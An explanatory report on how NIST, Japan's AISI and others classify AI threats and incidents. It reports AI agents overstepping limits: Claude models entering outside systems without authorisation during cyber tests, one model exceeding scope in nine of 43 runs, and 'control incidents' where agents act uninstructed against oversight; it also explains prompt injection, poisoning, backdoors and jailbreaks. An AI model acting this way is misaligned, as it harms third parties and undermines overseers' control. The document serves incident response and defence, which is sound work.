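# How governments classify AI threats: choosing criteria, setting the level of detail, and guiding incident response

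## What an AI threat taxonomy is and what governments use it for

An AI threat taxonomy is a published scheme that sorts threats to, or from, AI systems into named classes by stated criteria. Several governments now issue one. In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), which sorts attacks mainly by what the attacker wants to achieve. The same month, the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI, also written Japan AISI) published the first edition of a shorter catalogue. The second edition, *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (Japan AISI, 2026), sorts attacks by the part of the system the attacker acts on. The two taxonomies cover largely the same attacks, but readers learn different things from their class labels, and this difference matters most to someone handling an incident.

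### Five terms and one example

The basic vocabulary is not fully settled. NIST's glossary entry *Cyber Threat* collects more than twenty definitions of "threat", nearly all from NIST's own publications. Most are variants of one long sentence, but one is "the likelihood or frequency of a harmful event occurring", which most people would call a risk.

NIST's current incident response guide, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), gives workable definitions of three terms. A threat is any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation, its assets, individuals or the country through an information system, for instance by unauthorised access or denial of service. A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit or accidentally trigger. An incident is an occurrence that, without lawful authority,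 actually or imminently jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system, or one that breaks or is about to break a law or security policy. There is a separate dispute over what counts as an *AI* incident.

The clearest definition of "attack" comes from *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (Howard and Longstaff, 1998), which defines it as "a series of steps taken by an attacker to achieve an unauthorized result". The system's owner or administrator decides what is authorised, so steps that would otherwise be an attack are a security test if the owner has approved them. The definition in CISA's *Common Cybersecurity Terminology* (2020) is similar and covers both attempted and successful attacks.

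In J-AISI's catalogue, "impact" means the effect on the system, such as leakage of the model or wrong outputs. In risk management, it usually means how bad the damage is. For example, *Appendix B*, a glossary from ASPR, a US health-emergency agency, includes a NIST entry that defines "impact level" as "magnitude of harm". From here on, "impact" means the effect on the system, and "severity" means how bad the damage is.

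Suppose an email provider retrains its spam filter every week on messages that users have marked as spam or legitimate. (Vassilev and colleagues date the first poisoning attacks on spam filters to 2008.) The threat is that a spammer will feed the filter false examples. The vulnerability is that the provider accepts users' marks without checking them. In the attack, the spammer opens a few hundred accounts and, over some weeks, marks his own advertisements as legitimate. The incident begins when the provider trains on those marks, or arguably earlier, since NIST's definition includes imminent jeopardy. The impact is that the new filter lets the spammer's mail through. Any money customers then lose to him is a harm that results from that impact.

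The same kind of attack can have different impacts. Japan AISI lists three for poisoned training data: the model malfunctions, it leaks information about the rest of the training data, or it fails to "unlearn" records that the operator tries to delete. A responder who is told only that an incident involves "data poisoning" therefore knows to check the training data, but doesn't yet know which of these impacts has occurred.

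### Confidentiality, integrity, availability

Security specialists sort damage by three properties, known together as the CIA triad. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something. Integrity means that nobody has altered the data or the system's behaviour without authority. Availability means that the system works when its users need it. The spammer has violated integrity. If he had flooded the training set with random marks until the filter was useless, he would have attacked availability.

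The NIST taxonomy uses "privacy" where a security team would expect "confidentiality". Vassilev and colleagues explain that researchers in the field use "privacy" both for secrets about the model and for exposure of the people in its training data. J-AISI keeps the traditional word and tags every impact with confidentiality, integrity or availability, or occasionally two of them. It files "system compromise" under integrity and notes in a footnote that it can damage all three.

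### The attacks

In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data. In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with the model's parameters or with the program that trains it, for example by offering a doctored model for others to download. Either method can plant a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

An evasion attack alters the input at the time of use and leaves the model unchanged. For example, a spammer might misspell a few words to get past a filter, or someone might modify a stop sign so that a vision system classifies it as a speed limit sign.

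Model extraction means sending a model many queries and working out its architecture or parameters from the answers. According to Vassilev and colleagues, an attacker cannot make an exact copy but may be able to build a substitute that performs about as well. They add that extraction is often a step towards other attacks, which become stronger once the attacker knows the model's internals. In membership inference, the attacker finds out whether a particular record was in the training data. This is serious if the records describe patients of one clinic, for example, but harmless for most spam messages.

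Prompt injection affects systems built on large language models. These models receive the developer's instructions and all other text through the same channel, so an attacker can write text that the model follows as if it were an instruction. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the text in. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the text in a web page, document or email that the model will read later, and the user may not know it is there.

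Two common designs create more opportunities for indirect prompt injection. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system searches a store of documents for passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the model's input. Anyone who can write to the store can plant instructions or false information in it. J-AISI classifies this planting of data separately, as knowledge poisoning, and it works even when the training data is clean. The second design is the AI agent, a program that chooses its own actions towards a goal that someone else has set. An agent built on a language model may browse the web or run commands on a computer, and it feeds the results back into its own input. An injected instruction can therefore cause an agent to delete a file or leak a document, whereas a chatbot would only have produced a bad answer.

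### Who issues these schemes, and what they can require

Most of this material is advice. NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, writes security standards for federal agencies under a 2014 statute, and the Secretary of Commerce can make those standards binding on the agencies. Nelson and colleagues note that everyone else may use NIST's incident guide voluntarily. The AI taxonomy has even less force. Vassilev and colleagues state that it creates no legal requirement or defence.

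NIST also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the successor to the US AI Safety Institute. The US Department of Commerce tasked it with helping industry develop voluntary standards, making voluntary agreements with AI developers, and leading unclassified evaluations of risky capabilities. The centre now appears online as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and its role remains voluntary. Its recent output, as listed by NIST, includes key practices for incident readiness and response during the training and evaluation of advanced systems.

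J-AISI also issues guides rather than rules. It shares staff with Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency, including Kiribuchi, Zenitani, Semitsu and Nimura. *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025) is the paper version of the catalogue's first edition. *AI-IRS* (Nimura, 2026) presents J-AISI's work on extending ordinary cybersecurity incident response to AI systems.

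ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, publishes guidelines and reports. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes ENISA's framework of good practice for AI, which links risks and controls to stages of the AI life cycle, and notes that the agency keeps no repository of vulnerabilities. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue directives that bind federal civilian agencies, but most of what it publishes for companies is advice. In the UK government, the National Cyber Security Centre has published principles for securing machine learning, and the AI Security Institute supplied one of the NIST taxonomy's six authors.

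Legislatures create the duties to report. Article 73 of the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, both cited in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026), require certain companies to notify authorities of serious events. These laws contain their own definitions, so a company can classify an event correctly under the NIST or J-AISI scheme and still not know whether it has to report it.

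### Six uses that pull apart

People consult a threat taxonomy for at least six purposes, and they bring a different question each time.

| Use | The reader's question | What the classes need |
|---|---|---|
| Shared vocabulary | Do we mean the same thing by "poisoning"? | Clear definitions, wide adoption |
| Risk assessment | What could happen to this system, and how badly? | Full coverage, links to impacts |
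| Red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find flaws) | What should we try? | Detailed techniques and the access each one needs |
| Choice of controls | Which defences do we buy or build? | Links from attacks to mitigations |
| Incident triage (the first sorting of an event) | What is happening, and what do we do first? | Classes that fit early, partial evidence |
| Statistics | Is this kind of event becoming more common? | Few, stable classes that do not overlap |

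The issuing bodies claim only some of these uses. Vassilev and colleagues want to establish a common language that can inform later standards and practice guides, and they pair their attacks with mitigations. Japan AISI's *Updates on "Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems"* recommends the catalogue for writing red-team scenarios and as a reference for research. Neither body lists triage as a purpose, so it would be unfair to fault either scheme for failing at it, but responders will use them for triage anyway because they have few alternatives.

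The uses conflict in practice because staff tend to have only vague labels available when they make their first decisions about an incident. Suppose the email provider's staff notice that junk is getting through. Someone may have poisoned the training data or found a spelling that evades the filter, or the last update may have been bad. If the staff suspect an attacker, they can apply the label "integrity violation" within minutes, because it fits both kinds of attack. But for the same reason, it doesn't help them choose between restoring last month's filter and blocking a pattern of spelling. The label "data poisoning" would settle that choice, but they can't apply it with confidence until they have examined the training data.

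One solution is to use several schemes together. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, hosts taxonomies of causes alongside taxonomies of harms. Sidhu and colleagues argue that several taxonomies can coexist because they answer different questions, whereas conflicting definitions cause friction because they determine legal obligations. That seems right in principle, but applying several taxonomies takes more work. According to Sidhu and colleagues, nobody has applied any of these taxonomies to the whole database, which held 1,366 incidents in March 2026. Krawczyk and colleagues found that most entries carry only basic fields such as title, date and alleged deployer. If volunteers with no deadline leave the extra fields blank, responders under time pressure will probably do the same.

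### The classic tests

Security researchers faced this problem long before AI systems were the target. Howard, at Sandia National Laboratories, and Longstaff, at Carnegie Mellon University, drew on incidents reported to the CERT Coordination Center, an early internet emergency-response team, between 1989 and 1997. They took over six tests of a satisfactory taxonomy from a 1994 book by Edward Amoroso:

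- Mutually exclusive: whatever belongs in one class belongs in no other.
- Exhaustive: the classes together cover every possibility.
- Unambiguous: the classes are precise enough to leave no doubt, whoever is classifying.
- Repeatable: classifying the same thing again gives the same result, whoever does it.
- Accepted: the classes are logical and intuitive enough to win general approval.
- Useful: people can gain insight into the field from them.

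Howard and Longstaff then applied these tests to the schemes of their day, and most did badly. Lists of attack terms failed nearly all six. One list of 24 terms had separate entries for viruses and logic bombs, although a virus may contain a logic bomb and attackers combine methods. Sorting attacks by result (corruption, leakage or denial, roughly the CIA triad) did better on exclusivity, since many single attacks fit just one result. But putting every attack into so few categories gave "limited information or insight". The same criticism applies to any modern scheme that stops at the triad, but the NIST taxonomy has further levels beneath its goals.

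Their own solution was to divide an attack into five parts: the tool the attacker uses, the vulnerability it exploits, the action performed, the target, and the unauthorised result. They also distinguished attacks from incidents, so an intrusion involving several methods no longer had to fit a single class. They wrote that a taxonomy only approximates reality, and that even a satisfactory one will fall short on some of the tests, particularly when the data are uncertain, as security data usually are.

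The tests also conflict with one another. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether incident classes can be both exclusive and exhaustive without becoming too coarse to be informative. Howard and Longstaff define "useful" as giving insight into a field of inquiry, which is a researcher's standard. A scheme could pass all six tests and still leave the email provider's staff unsure whether to take the filter offline.

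## Deciding which events the taxonomy covers

The designer of a taxonomy has to decide which events it covers before sorting them into classes. A taxonomy of attacks, for example, covers a spammer who poisons an email provider's training data but not an engineer who ships a bad update. Official bodies have different rules for which events to include, and several incidents from 2026 are hard to place under any of them.

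### NIST's two categories

In July 2025, the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which gave NIST the task of bringing AI into the standards and working methods of incident response teams. NIST held a workshop on the subject on 14 May 2026. The opening presentation, *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), proposed two categories.

In an AI cybersecurity incident, someone attacks the AI system. NIST took its working definition from a playbook by CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative. The definition covers any occurrence that, without lawful authority, damages or is about to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the AI system, another system that the AI enables or creates, or the information stored on either. Examples include prompt injection, data poisoning, model theft, membership inference and model inversion (reconstructing training data from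 a model's answers). They also include supply chain tampering and break-ins to the cloud services or chips that run a model.

In an AI-induced incident, an AI system's development, use or malfunction causes harm without any compromise of the system's security. Raunak and Cihon write that NIST may count only some harms, such as those to national security and public safety. Their examples of misuse include a criminal who gets a model's help with a bioweapon and a state that runs hacking operations through several accounts with an AI provider. Their examples of malfunction include hallucinations, sycophancy that encourages a user's delusions, failures in critical infrastructure, and reward hacking, in which a model scores well on its objective in a way its designers did not want.

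The definition of attacks includes imminent damage, but the definition of misuse and malfunction requires harm that has already happened. If an AI system at a power station issues a dangerous command and an operator cancels it, the event fits neither category, because nobody attacked the system and nobody was harmed.

The border between attack and misuse is also unclear. Raunak and Cihon list model theft as an attack, but they list training an uncensored copy of a model through distillation (training a new model on another's answers) as misuse. Both can begin with a large number of queries, and the company receiving them can't tell from the queries alone what the sender plans to do with the answers. McGregor (2026), who runs the AI Incident Database, suggested a more practical test at the same workshop, in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*. McGregor separates security incidents, misuse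 and accidents, but treats misuse as a security incident whenever the provider has guardrails that should have refused the request. A provider can apply this test by reading its own rules, though the same request could then be a security incident at one company and only misuse at another.

Some incidents involve AI but not an AI system that the victim owns. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, pointed out that AI can be the victim in an incident, a deceiver (writing better phishing emails, say) or a force-multiplier that runs a whole hacking campaign. NIST's working definition of an AI cybersecurity incident covers the victim role but not the deceiver role. This gap matters for the incident response guide, SP 800-61, because its readers are response teams in all kinds of organisations, including those that use no AI.

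In May, NIST planned two workstreams based on the same distinction. In one, it would update cybersecurity incident response to cover attacks on AI. In the other, it would write recommendations for responding to misuse and malfunction, particularly where they threaten national security or public safety. NIST divided the workshop's breakout sessions the same way.

### Agents that break their limits

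NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026) defines a type of event that fits neither category neatly. Its ten voluntary practices are for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable AI agents. (By then NIST was writing "SI", for "super intelligence", where its May slides had "AI".) The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or means of human oversight. The limits can be implicit, and the event counts even if it affects nobody outside the organisation.

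A footnote distinguishes control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or some information is the target. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's server without authorisation. But an agent that makes an unauthorised payment, or moves machinery it should have left alone, may cause a control incident without compromising anyone's information.

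"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. If an agent emails customer records to a stranger because of hidden text on a web page, the agencies regard the action as instructed and do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident. They treat the actions of a model with a deliberately planted backdoor the same way. The agent would have caused a control incident only if it had sent the records without such direction. The two events look identical from the outside, so staff need the agent's full input to classify either one.

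The document also defines a near-miss as an event that did not become a control incident but carried an imminent or reasonably foreseeable risk of becoming one. This partly fills the gap in the May definitions, though only for agents.

In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin, introduced the report of the May workshop, which more than 400 people had attended. The bulletin adds "unintended actions" to misuse and malfunction, and it lists the update of SP 800-61 as future work. NIST commits only to exploring new resources for model developers, so the work on attacks seems to be further along. A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of adversarial machine learning that concentrates on agentic systems, with comments open until 18 December. The draft still covers only attacks and their mitigations. The agency's most detailed set of classes therefore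 omits agents that break their limits without an attacker's help, although another NIST document defines them.

### Where others draw the line

J-AISI has two documents with different scopes, one of which, its attack catalogue, leaves out the theft of a model through an ordinary network flaw. This is partly justified because a thief who exploits an unpatched server copies a model in the same way as a payroll file, and conventional security guides already cover the method. NIST's working definition does not exclude such thefts. A company that has just lost its model would probably prefer NIST's rule, because the theft can give a rival a free copy and let an attacker study the model's internals, and these consequences are specific to AI.

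J-AISI's *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) is much broader. It defines an AI incident as an event in which a system's behaviour departs unexpectedly from ethical norms or safety standards and exceeds what society or the organisation will tolerate. An event can meet this definition without an attacker or actual harm. However, the definition would do badly on the long-standing test of repeatability, because two companies with different risk tolerances could disagree about whether the same chatbot's outburst was an incident.

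The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses harm as its criterion. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition, which requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system lead directly or indirectly to one of four harms: injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of human rights or of certain legal protections, or harm to property, communities or the environment. The EU AI Act defines a serious incident similarly.

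*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches in a taxonomy for reporting AI security incidents. An event qualifies only if it affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to one of the OECD's four harms. If the email provider's staff found the spammer's false marks an hour before the weekly retraining, they would already have an incident under NIST's definition, because damage was imminent. They would not have one under the combined definition, and might still not have one if the poisoned filter went live but the extra junk only annoyed people.

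According to SecurityWeek, a CISA exercise on AI incidents used almost the same definition that NIST now uses, but counted only incidents serious enough to disrupt the system's behaviour and require intervention. That threshold makes sense for an exercise, where participants need something to do. In a permanent scheme, it would exclude most covert thefts, because a model keeps working normally while someone extracts it or tests which patients were in its training data.

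These rules also differ on near misses. The OECD's definition excludes them, while the AI Incident Database accepts "near harm" events and AIAAIC, another public repository, accepts events that could cause harm. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk fields routinely collect near misses and that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. The objection to including them is that almost any error could have hurt someone in slightly different circumstances, so the category has no natural limit. This is a serious problem for a law that penalises companies for failing to report, but a smaller one for a taxonomy, which can put a near miss in the same class as the incident it almost became and label it a near miss.

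### What 169 old incidents can support

The best-known figure in favour of a broad scope comes from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. Its 2021 analysis, cited in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), looked at 169 AI incidents that the public media had covered between 1988 and 2021. About 160 of them (95%) involved no attacker, so a taxonomy limited to attacks would have excluded them. In-Q-Tel's list of unintentional failures includes discrimination, unauthorised decisions, user error and data drift, in which the world changes and the model's training data no longer match it.

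That result is a reason to hesitate before presenting an attack taxonomy as a general guide to AI incidents. The true share of attacks among all incidents may differ from 5%, though, because journalists can report only what they learn about. Applicants rejected by a biased hiring tool may complain to a newspaper, but a company whose model is stolen may never discover the theft, and has good reasons to keep quiet if it does. Bieringer and colleagues found that most incident databases still rely on media articles rather than reports from the organisations involved. Violet Turri of Carnegie Mellon University also identified reliance on second-hand accounts as a weakness of current records, according to a talk summary in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists*.

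Some evidence suggests that the channel affects what a collection contains. Two databases in the comparison by Bieringer and colleagues take submissions rather than media reports. Huntr, a security database, held more than 2,300 entries by July 2026, and the AI Risk Database held more than 2,000 on AI security. These collections aren't directly comparable with In-Q-Tel's, because a flaw that a researcher reports may never have harmed anyone. Still, someone who counted only news stories would probably greatly underestimate the number of security problems.

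The figure also covers incidents only through 2021, before most people had used a chatbot, and its division into intentional and unintentional failures barely covers cases in which the AI works as designed for a malicious user. All of In-Q-Tel's listed intentional failures are attacks on a model, such as backdoors and data poisoning. McGregor warned the May workshop that misuse is "approaching an infinity", with deepfakes as his main example. In many of these cases, someone harms a victim without attacking an AI system. An updated count might well find a much lower share of unintentional incidents, but taxonomies that cover only attacks on AI systems would be just as incomplete.

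### Testing the rules on agents in 2026

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests built by the same evaluation partner. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration gave the models access to the open internet. The models ran without their usual cyber safeguards, which is standard in such tests.

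The owners of those outside systems suffered a cybersecurity incident in the ordinary sense. It was not an *AI* cybersecurity incident as NIST defines it, unless the systems that Claude entered were AI systems or depended on one. Under the May split, the events are AI-induced incidents if unauthorised access counts as harm. Under the October definition they look like control incidents, even though the operator had told the models to attack and had misinformed them about the target. The simulation is better read as a limit on the task, since the definition includes implicit limits and its examples include an agent exploiting a misconfiguration that humans had introduced.

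Anthropic's explanation of the incidents changed as it investigated. On 31 July, Simmons (2026) reported in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* that the company attributed them to failures in the testing environment. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. So these malfunctions had at least two causes, one in the test and one in the model. A scheme that allows one cause per incident would have recorded the misconfiguration and left out the models' faults.

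A test by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) shows more clearly how a model can contribute to an incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network and deliberately enabled internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations. An accidental connection did not cause this incident, but the institute has since stopped enabling internet access by default, which suggests that the design of the test also mattered.

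The two cases also show that there is no settled way to count incidents. Anthropic describes four incidents in its partner's tests but only one in the UK test, which had nine offending runs. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many.

An event is harder to classify when nobody outside the AI developer knows the agent's instructions. Suppose a developer's agent breaks into a government health portal, and the government finds out only months later. The people who run the portal would classify this as unauthorised access to a government system, whatever caused it. Whether it is also a control incident depends on what the agent's operator had asked for and allowed, and the portal's logs are unlikely to show this.

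The table applies the rules to three events: the theft of a model, the Claude test incidents, and a hypothetical case in which a firewall stops an agent from leaving its test network.

| Scope rule | Model stolen through an unpatched server | Claude models entering outside systems | Agent stopped at the firewall |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-AISI attack catalogue | Out | Out | Out |
| NIST: AI cybersecurity incident | In | Out, unless the outside system was AI | Out |
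| NIST: AI-induced incident | Out | In, if access counts as harm | Out |
| NIST, NSA and CISA: control incident | Out | In | Near-miss |
| OECD: AI incident | Doubtful | In, if one of the four harms followed | Out |
| Bieringer and colleagues: AI security incident | In, if one of the four harms followed | Out, unless the outside system was AI | Out |
| J-AISI incident guide | Out | In | Depends on risk tolerance |

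None of the seven rules clearly covers all three events. The attack catalogue covers none of them, although all three would worry a security team.

The distinction between source and target determines who is responsible for each part of the response. The owner of the system that an agent entered has to remove the intruder, change passwords and find out what it read, all of which existing procedures cover. The developer has to stop the agent, keep the transcripts and look for other cases, which can be an enormous job. Anthropic's first search covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a set containing a fourth incident, which happened in January and was found in August. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases as serious. No victim could have done that search, but Anthropic can't see everything that happened inside a victim's network.

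Each side therefore depends on the other for information. Under the October practices, developers should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and set up channels through which outsiders can report incidents. Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that this guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The criticism is partly justified, since the practices are voluntary and written primarily for the organisations running the agents. Victims can still use SP 800-61, but that guide doesn't cover the possibility that the intruder may be an agent someone else is testing, or whom to contact.

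### Narrow or broad

The strongest practical reason to keep a taxonomy narrow is that companies already have security teams responsible for handling security incidents, with procedures, tools and the authority to disconnect systems. Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services wrote in his abstract for the NIST workshop that responding to incidents involving AI systems "is not a new discipline". He said the planning cycle is the same, but the assets and failure modes are new. A taxonomy that also covered discrimination, hallucinations and deepfakes would send these teams many cases they aren't trained to handle.

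A narrow scheme may also attract better data. McGregor observed that companies already collaborate on security problems because this makes their products more secure. They need records of accidents just as much, but those records can be used against them in product liability cases. He therefore considers security incidents "commercially simpler" to collect, despite the technical and bureaucratic difficulties.

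An attack-only scope is hard to apply because it depends on the cause of an incident, which is often the last thing anyone finds out. Brennen warns that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong. J-AISI's incident guide says that staff often detect an AI incident as an ordinary cybersecurity incident and connect it with the AI only after analysis. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A customer who complains that the spam filter has stopped working doesn't know whether an attacker caused the problem. If the first question on the form is "Was this an attack?", the staff have to guess, and a wrong guess may send the case to a team that never looks at the training data.

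Both arguments can be right because they apply to different stages. A broad rule suits intake, where staff decide whether to open a case. It should rest on things they can observe, such as an AI system acting outside its limits or someone gaining unauthorized access to it. It should also cover near misses and let staff record the cause as unknown. A narrow attack taxonomy becomes useful once the evidence points to an attacker. The drawback is that someone has to be responsible for the unexplained cases until then. If the scheme doesn't name that person, the security team and the engineers will probably pass those cases back and forth.

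Brennen proposes writing a short-term containment plan before deployment that sets out what to do with a system while people look for the cause of an incident. For the spam filter, the plan might be to restore the last version that worked and keep a copy of the suspect training data. That would help whether the update was poisoned or just faulty, so the provider could act before knowing which. It would do little against a spammer who had found a new spelling, but if the restored filter failed in the same way, the staff would have a reason to look at the incoming mail.

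## Classifying by the attacker's goal: the NIST scheme

Once the email provider's staff have evidence of an attacker, they can look the attack up in a taxonomy. NIST's taxonomy (AI 100-2 E2025), by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts attacks by the type of AI system and then by the attacker's goal. It also describes the attacker's access, knowledge and timing. This is a natural order for someone planning an attack, but staff investigating one usually learn these things in a different order.

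### System type, then goal

The first division is between predictive AI, which assigns labels or numbers to data, as an ordinary spam filter does, and generative AI, such as a chatbot, which produces text, images or other content. Some systems are hard to place because people also use generative models for predictive tasks. For example, an email provider might replace its spam filter with a language model that reads each email and labels it as spam or legitimate. A spammer could then add a hidden line telling the model to approve his message. This is an evasion attack if the filter counts as predictive, but an indirect prompt injection if it counts as generative.

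The scheme's second division is by the attacker's goal, which Vassilev and colleagues define by the property of the system that the attacker wants to violate. A goal therefore differs from a motive. In one of their examples, a New Jersey man wore wigs to get fake driver's licences past a face recognition service as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. His motive was money, but his goal in NIST's sense was to make the system misidentify him.

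Attacks on predictive AI have three possible goals. In an availability breakdown, the attacker tries to deny other people timely and reliable service. In an integrity violation, the attacker tries to make the system produce outputs that serve the attacker's aims. In a privacy compromise, the attacker tries to obtain restricted information about the training data or the model. NIST's definitions of the first two require "deliberate interference", so staff can't apply either term to a bad update, even if its effects are similar.

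Attackers of generative AI can have a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around technical restrictions the owner has placed on the system. The usual method is a jailbreak, a prompt that gets the model to do what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. Whether a jailbreak counts as misuse depends on who uses it. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to get forbidden instructions is enabling misuse. Vassilev and colleagues treat it as an integrity attack if he plants similar text on a web page to take control of a stranger's assistant.

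NIST lists supply-chain attacks as a fifth heading beside the four goals. This is a little odd, because a supplier is a way into a system rather than a goal, and someone who publishes a doctored model could be pursuing any of the four. NIST's diagrams of the taxonomy show only the goals.

### Access, knowledge and timing

Vassilev and colleagues use the term "capabilities" for the things an attacker controls. For predictive AI, these can include the training data, the model's parameters, the source code, the inputs during use, and the ability to send queries. They also consider whether the attacker can choose the labels on his training examples. For generative AI, they add control of resources, such as documents and web pages that the model will read.

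The attacker's knowledge of the system ranges from complete in white-box attacks to little or none in black-box attacks, with gray-box attacks in between. The remaining property is the stage at which the attacker acts, either during training or after deployment.

These properties are usually conditions for a class of attack. For example, a backdoor attack that makes a predictive model misclassify inputs normally requires control of the training data, to plant the trigger, and of later inputs, to set it off. Vassilev and colleagues write that no other attack in the literature requires both.

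In a few cases, however, one of these properties defines a separate class. Black-box evasion has its own entry, although it differs from other evasion only in what the attacker knows. Clean-label poisoning is separate from ordinary data poisoning because the attacker can add training examples but can't choose their labels. The lowest level of the hierarchy therefore classifies attacks partly by technique and partly by the attacker's access and knowledge.

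Knowing the attacker's capability is often more useful to responders than knowing the goal. If they know that the attacker controlled a document the model reads, they know where to start looking, whatever the goal was.

### The identifiers

The index in the 2025 edition gives every class an identifier starting with "NISTAML". The first two digits after the point stand for an attacker's goal or for the supply chain, and a third digit identifies the class. The table leaves out the prefix.

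| Heading | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Availability (.01) | Model poisoning .011; clean-label poisoning .012; data poisoning .013; energy-latency .014 | Data poisoning .013; indirect prompt injection .015; prompt injection .018 |
| Integrity (.02) | Clean-label poisoning .012; clean-label backdoor .021; evasion .022; backdoor poisoning .023; targeted poisoning .024; black-box evasion .025; model poisoning .026 | Data poisoning .013; indirect prompt injection .015; prompt injection .018; backdoor poisoning .023; targeted poisoning .024; misaligned outputs .027 |
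| Privacy (.03) | Model extraction .031; reconstruction .032; membership inference .033; property inference .034 | Indirect prompt injection .015; prompt injection .018; backdoor poisoning .023; membership inference .033; prompt extraction .035; leaking information from user interactions .036; training data attacks .037; data extraction .038; compromising connected resources .039 |
| Misuse (.04) | None | Prompt injection .018 |
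| Supply chain (.05) | Model poisoning .051 | Model poisoning .051 |

An energy-latency attack uses inputs that make the model consume as much time or power as possible. In property inference, the attacker learns something about the training data as a whole, such as the share of records from one ethnic group. Entry .018 covers direct prompt injection.

A spammer who marks his own advertisements as legitimate is attacking a predictive system, the spam filter. He wants it to make a particular mistake, so his goal is an integrity violation. He acts during training and controls both the examples and their labels. Vassilev and colleagues describe this method, called label flipping, under targeted poisoning, so the identifier is .024. They warn that targeted poisoning is "notoriously challenging to defend against" and suggest controlling access to the training data, checking the data and recording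 where they came from.

Staff in a hurry who know only that the training data contain false examples would probably look for "data poisoning" and could easily end up at the wrong entry. For predictive AI, that name appears only under availability, as .013, where the entry describes attacks that make a filter worse at everything. According to the entry, operators can usually detect such attacks by watching standard measures such as accuracy. A spammer who has changed only how the filter classifies his own mail might barely affect those measures.

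In the second example, the provider adds a language-model assistant that reads customers' mail. An attacker sends a customer an email with hidden text telling the assistant to forward certain messages to him. The system is generative, and the attacker's goal is a privacy compromise. He acts after deployment, and his capability is resource control, because he can put text where the model will read it. The attack is therefore classified as indirect prompt injection (.015) and, within that category, as compromising connected resources (.039). If the hidden text also told the assistant to send copies of the email to all the customer's contacts, it would also be an integrity attack.

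The example also shows that the first two digits of an identifier don't always show every goal it is listed under. The identifier .015 begins with the code for availability, but the index also lists it under integrity and privacy. The index has 36 entries but only 23 different identifiers, five of which appear under more than one goal. Software that read the goal from the first two digits would therefore misfile many attacks.

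The index also has some gaps. The text gives the numbers .016 and .017 to two kinds of availability attack by indirect prompt injection, but neither number is in the index. The diagram for generative AI includes fine-tuning circumvention, in which someone retrains a model to remove its refusals, but this attack has no identifier. On the web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues, NIST has acknowledged an error on the first page of the index and plans to correct it in a future revision.

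### Why goals

Vassilev and colleagues give only brief reasons for their criteria. They chose availability, integrity and privacy because these match the main types of violation that specialists consider when analysing a system's security. They also wanted a standard terminology that "unifies existing work". Their classes of poisoning, for instance, draw on an earlier framework by Cinà and colleagues. They based the taxonomy on a literature review, conversations with experts and their own research.

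This background probably explains much of the taxonomy's structure. Researchers who design an attack start with a goal and work out how to achieve it. In many white-box evasion attacks, they write the goal as a mathematical function and have a computer search for the input that best satisfies it. A taxonomy organised by goals therefore suits the papers it draws on. A responder, however, starts with traces of an attack and may never learn the goal.

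The attacks described in the literature may also differ from those criminals use. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study of a commercial detector of phishing pages, in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used fairly simple tricks, such as cropping, masking and blurring images, rather than the optimisation methods common in academic papers. The study covers only one product, but it suggests that a class of attack can matter more in research than in practice.

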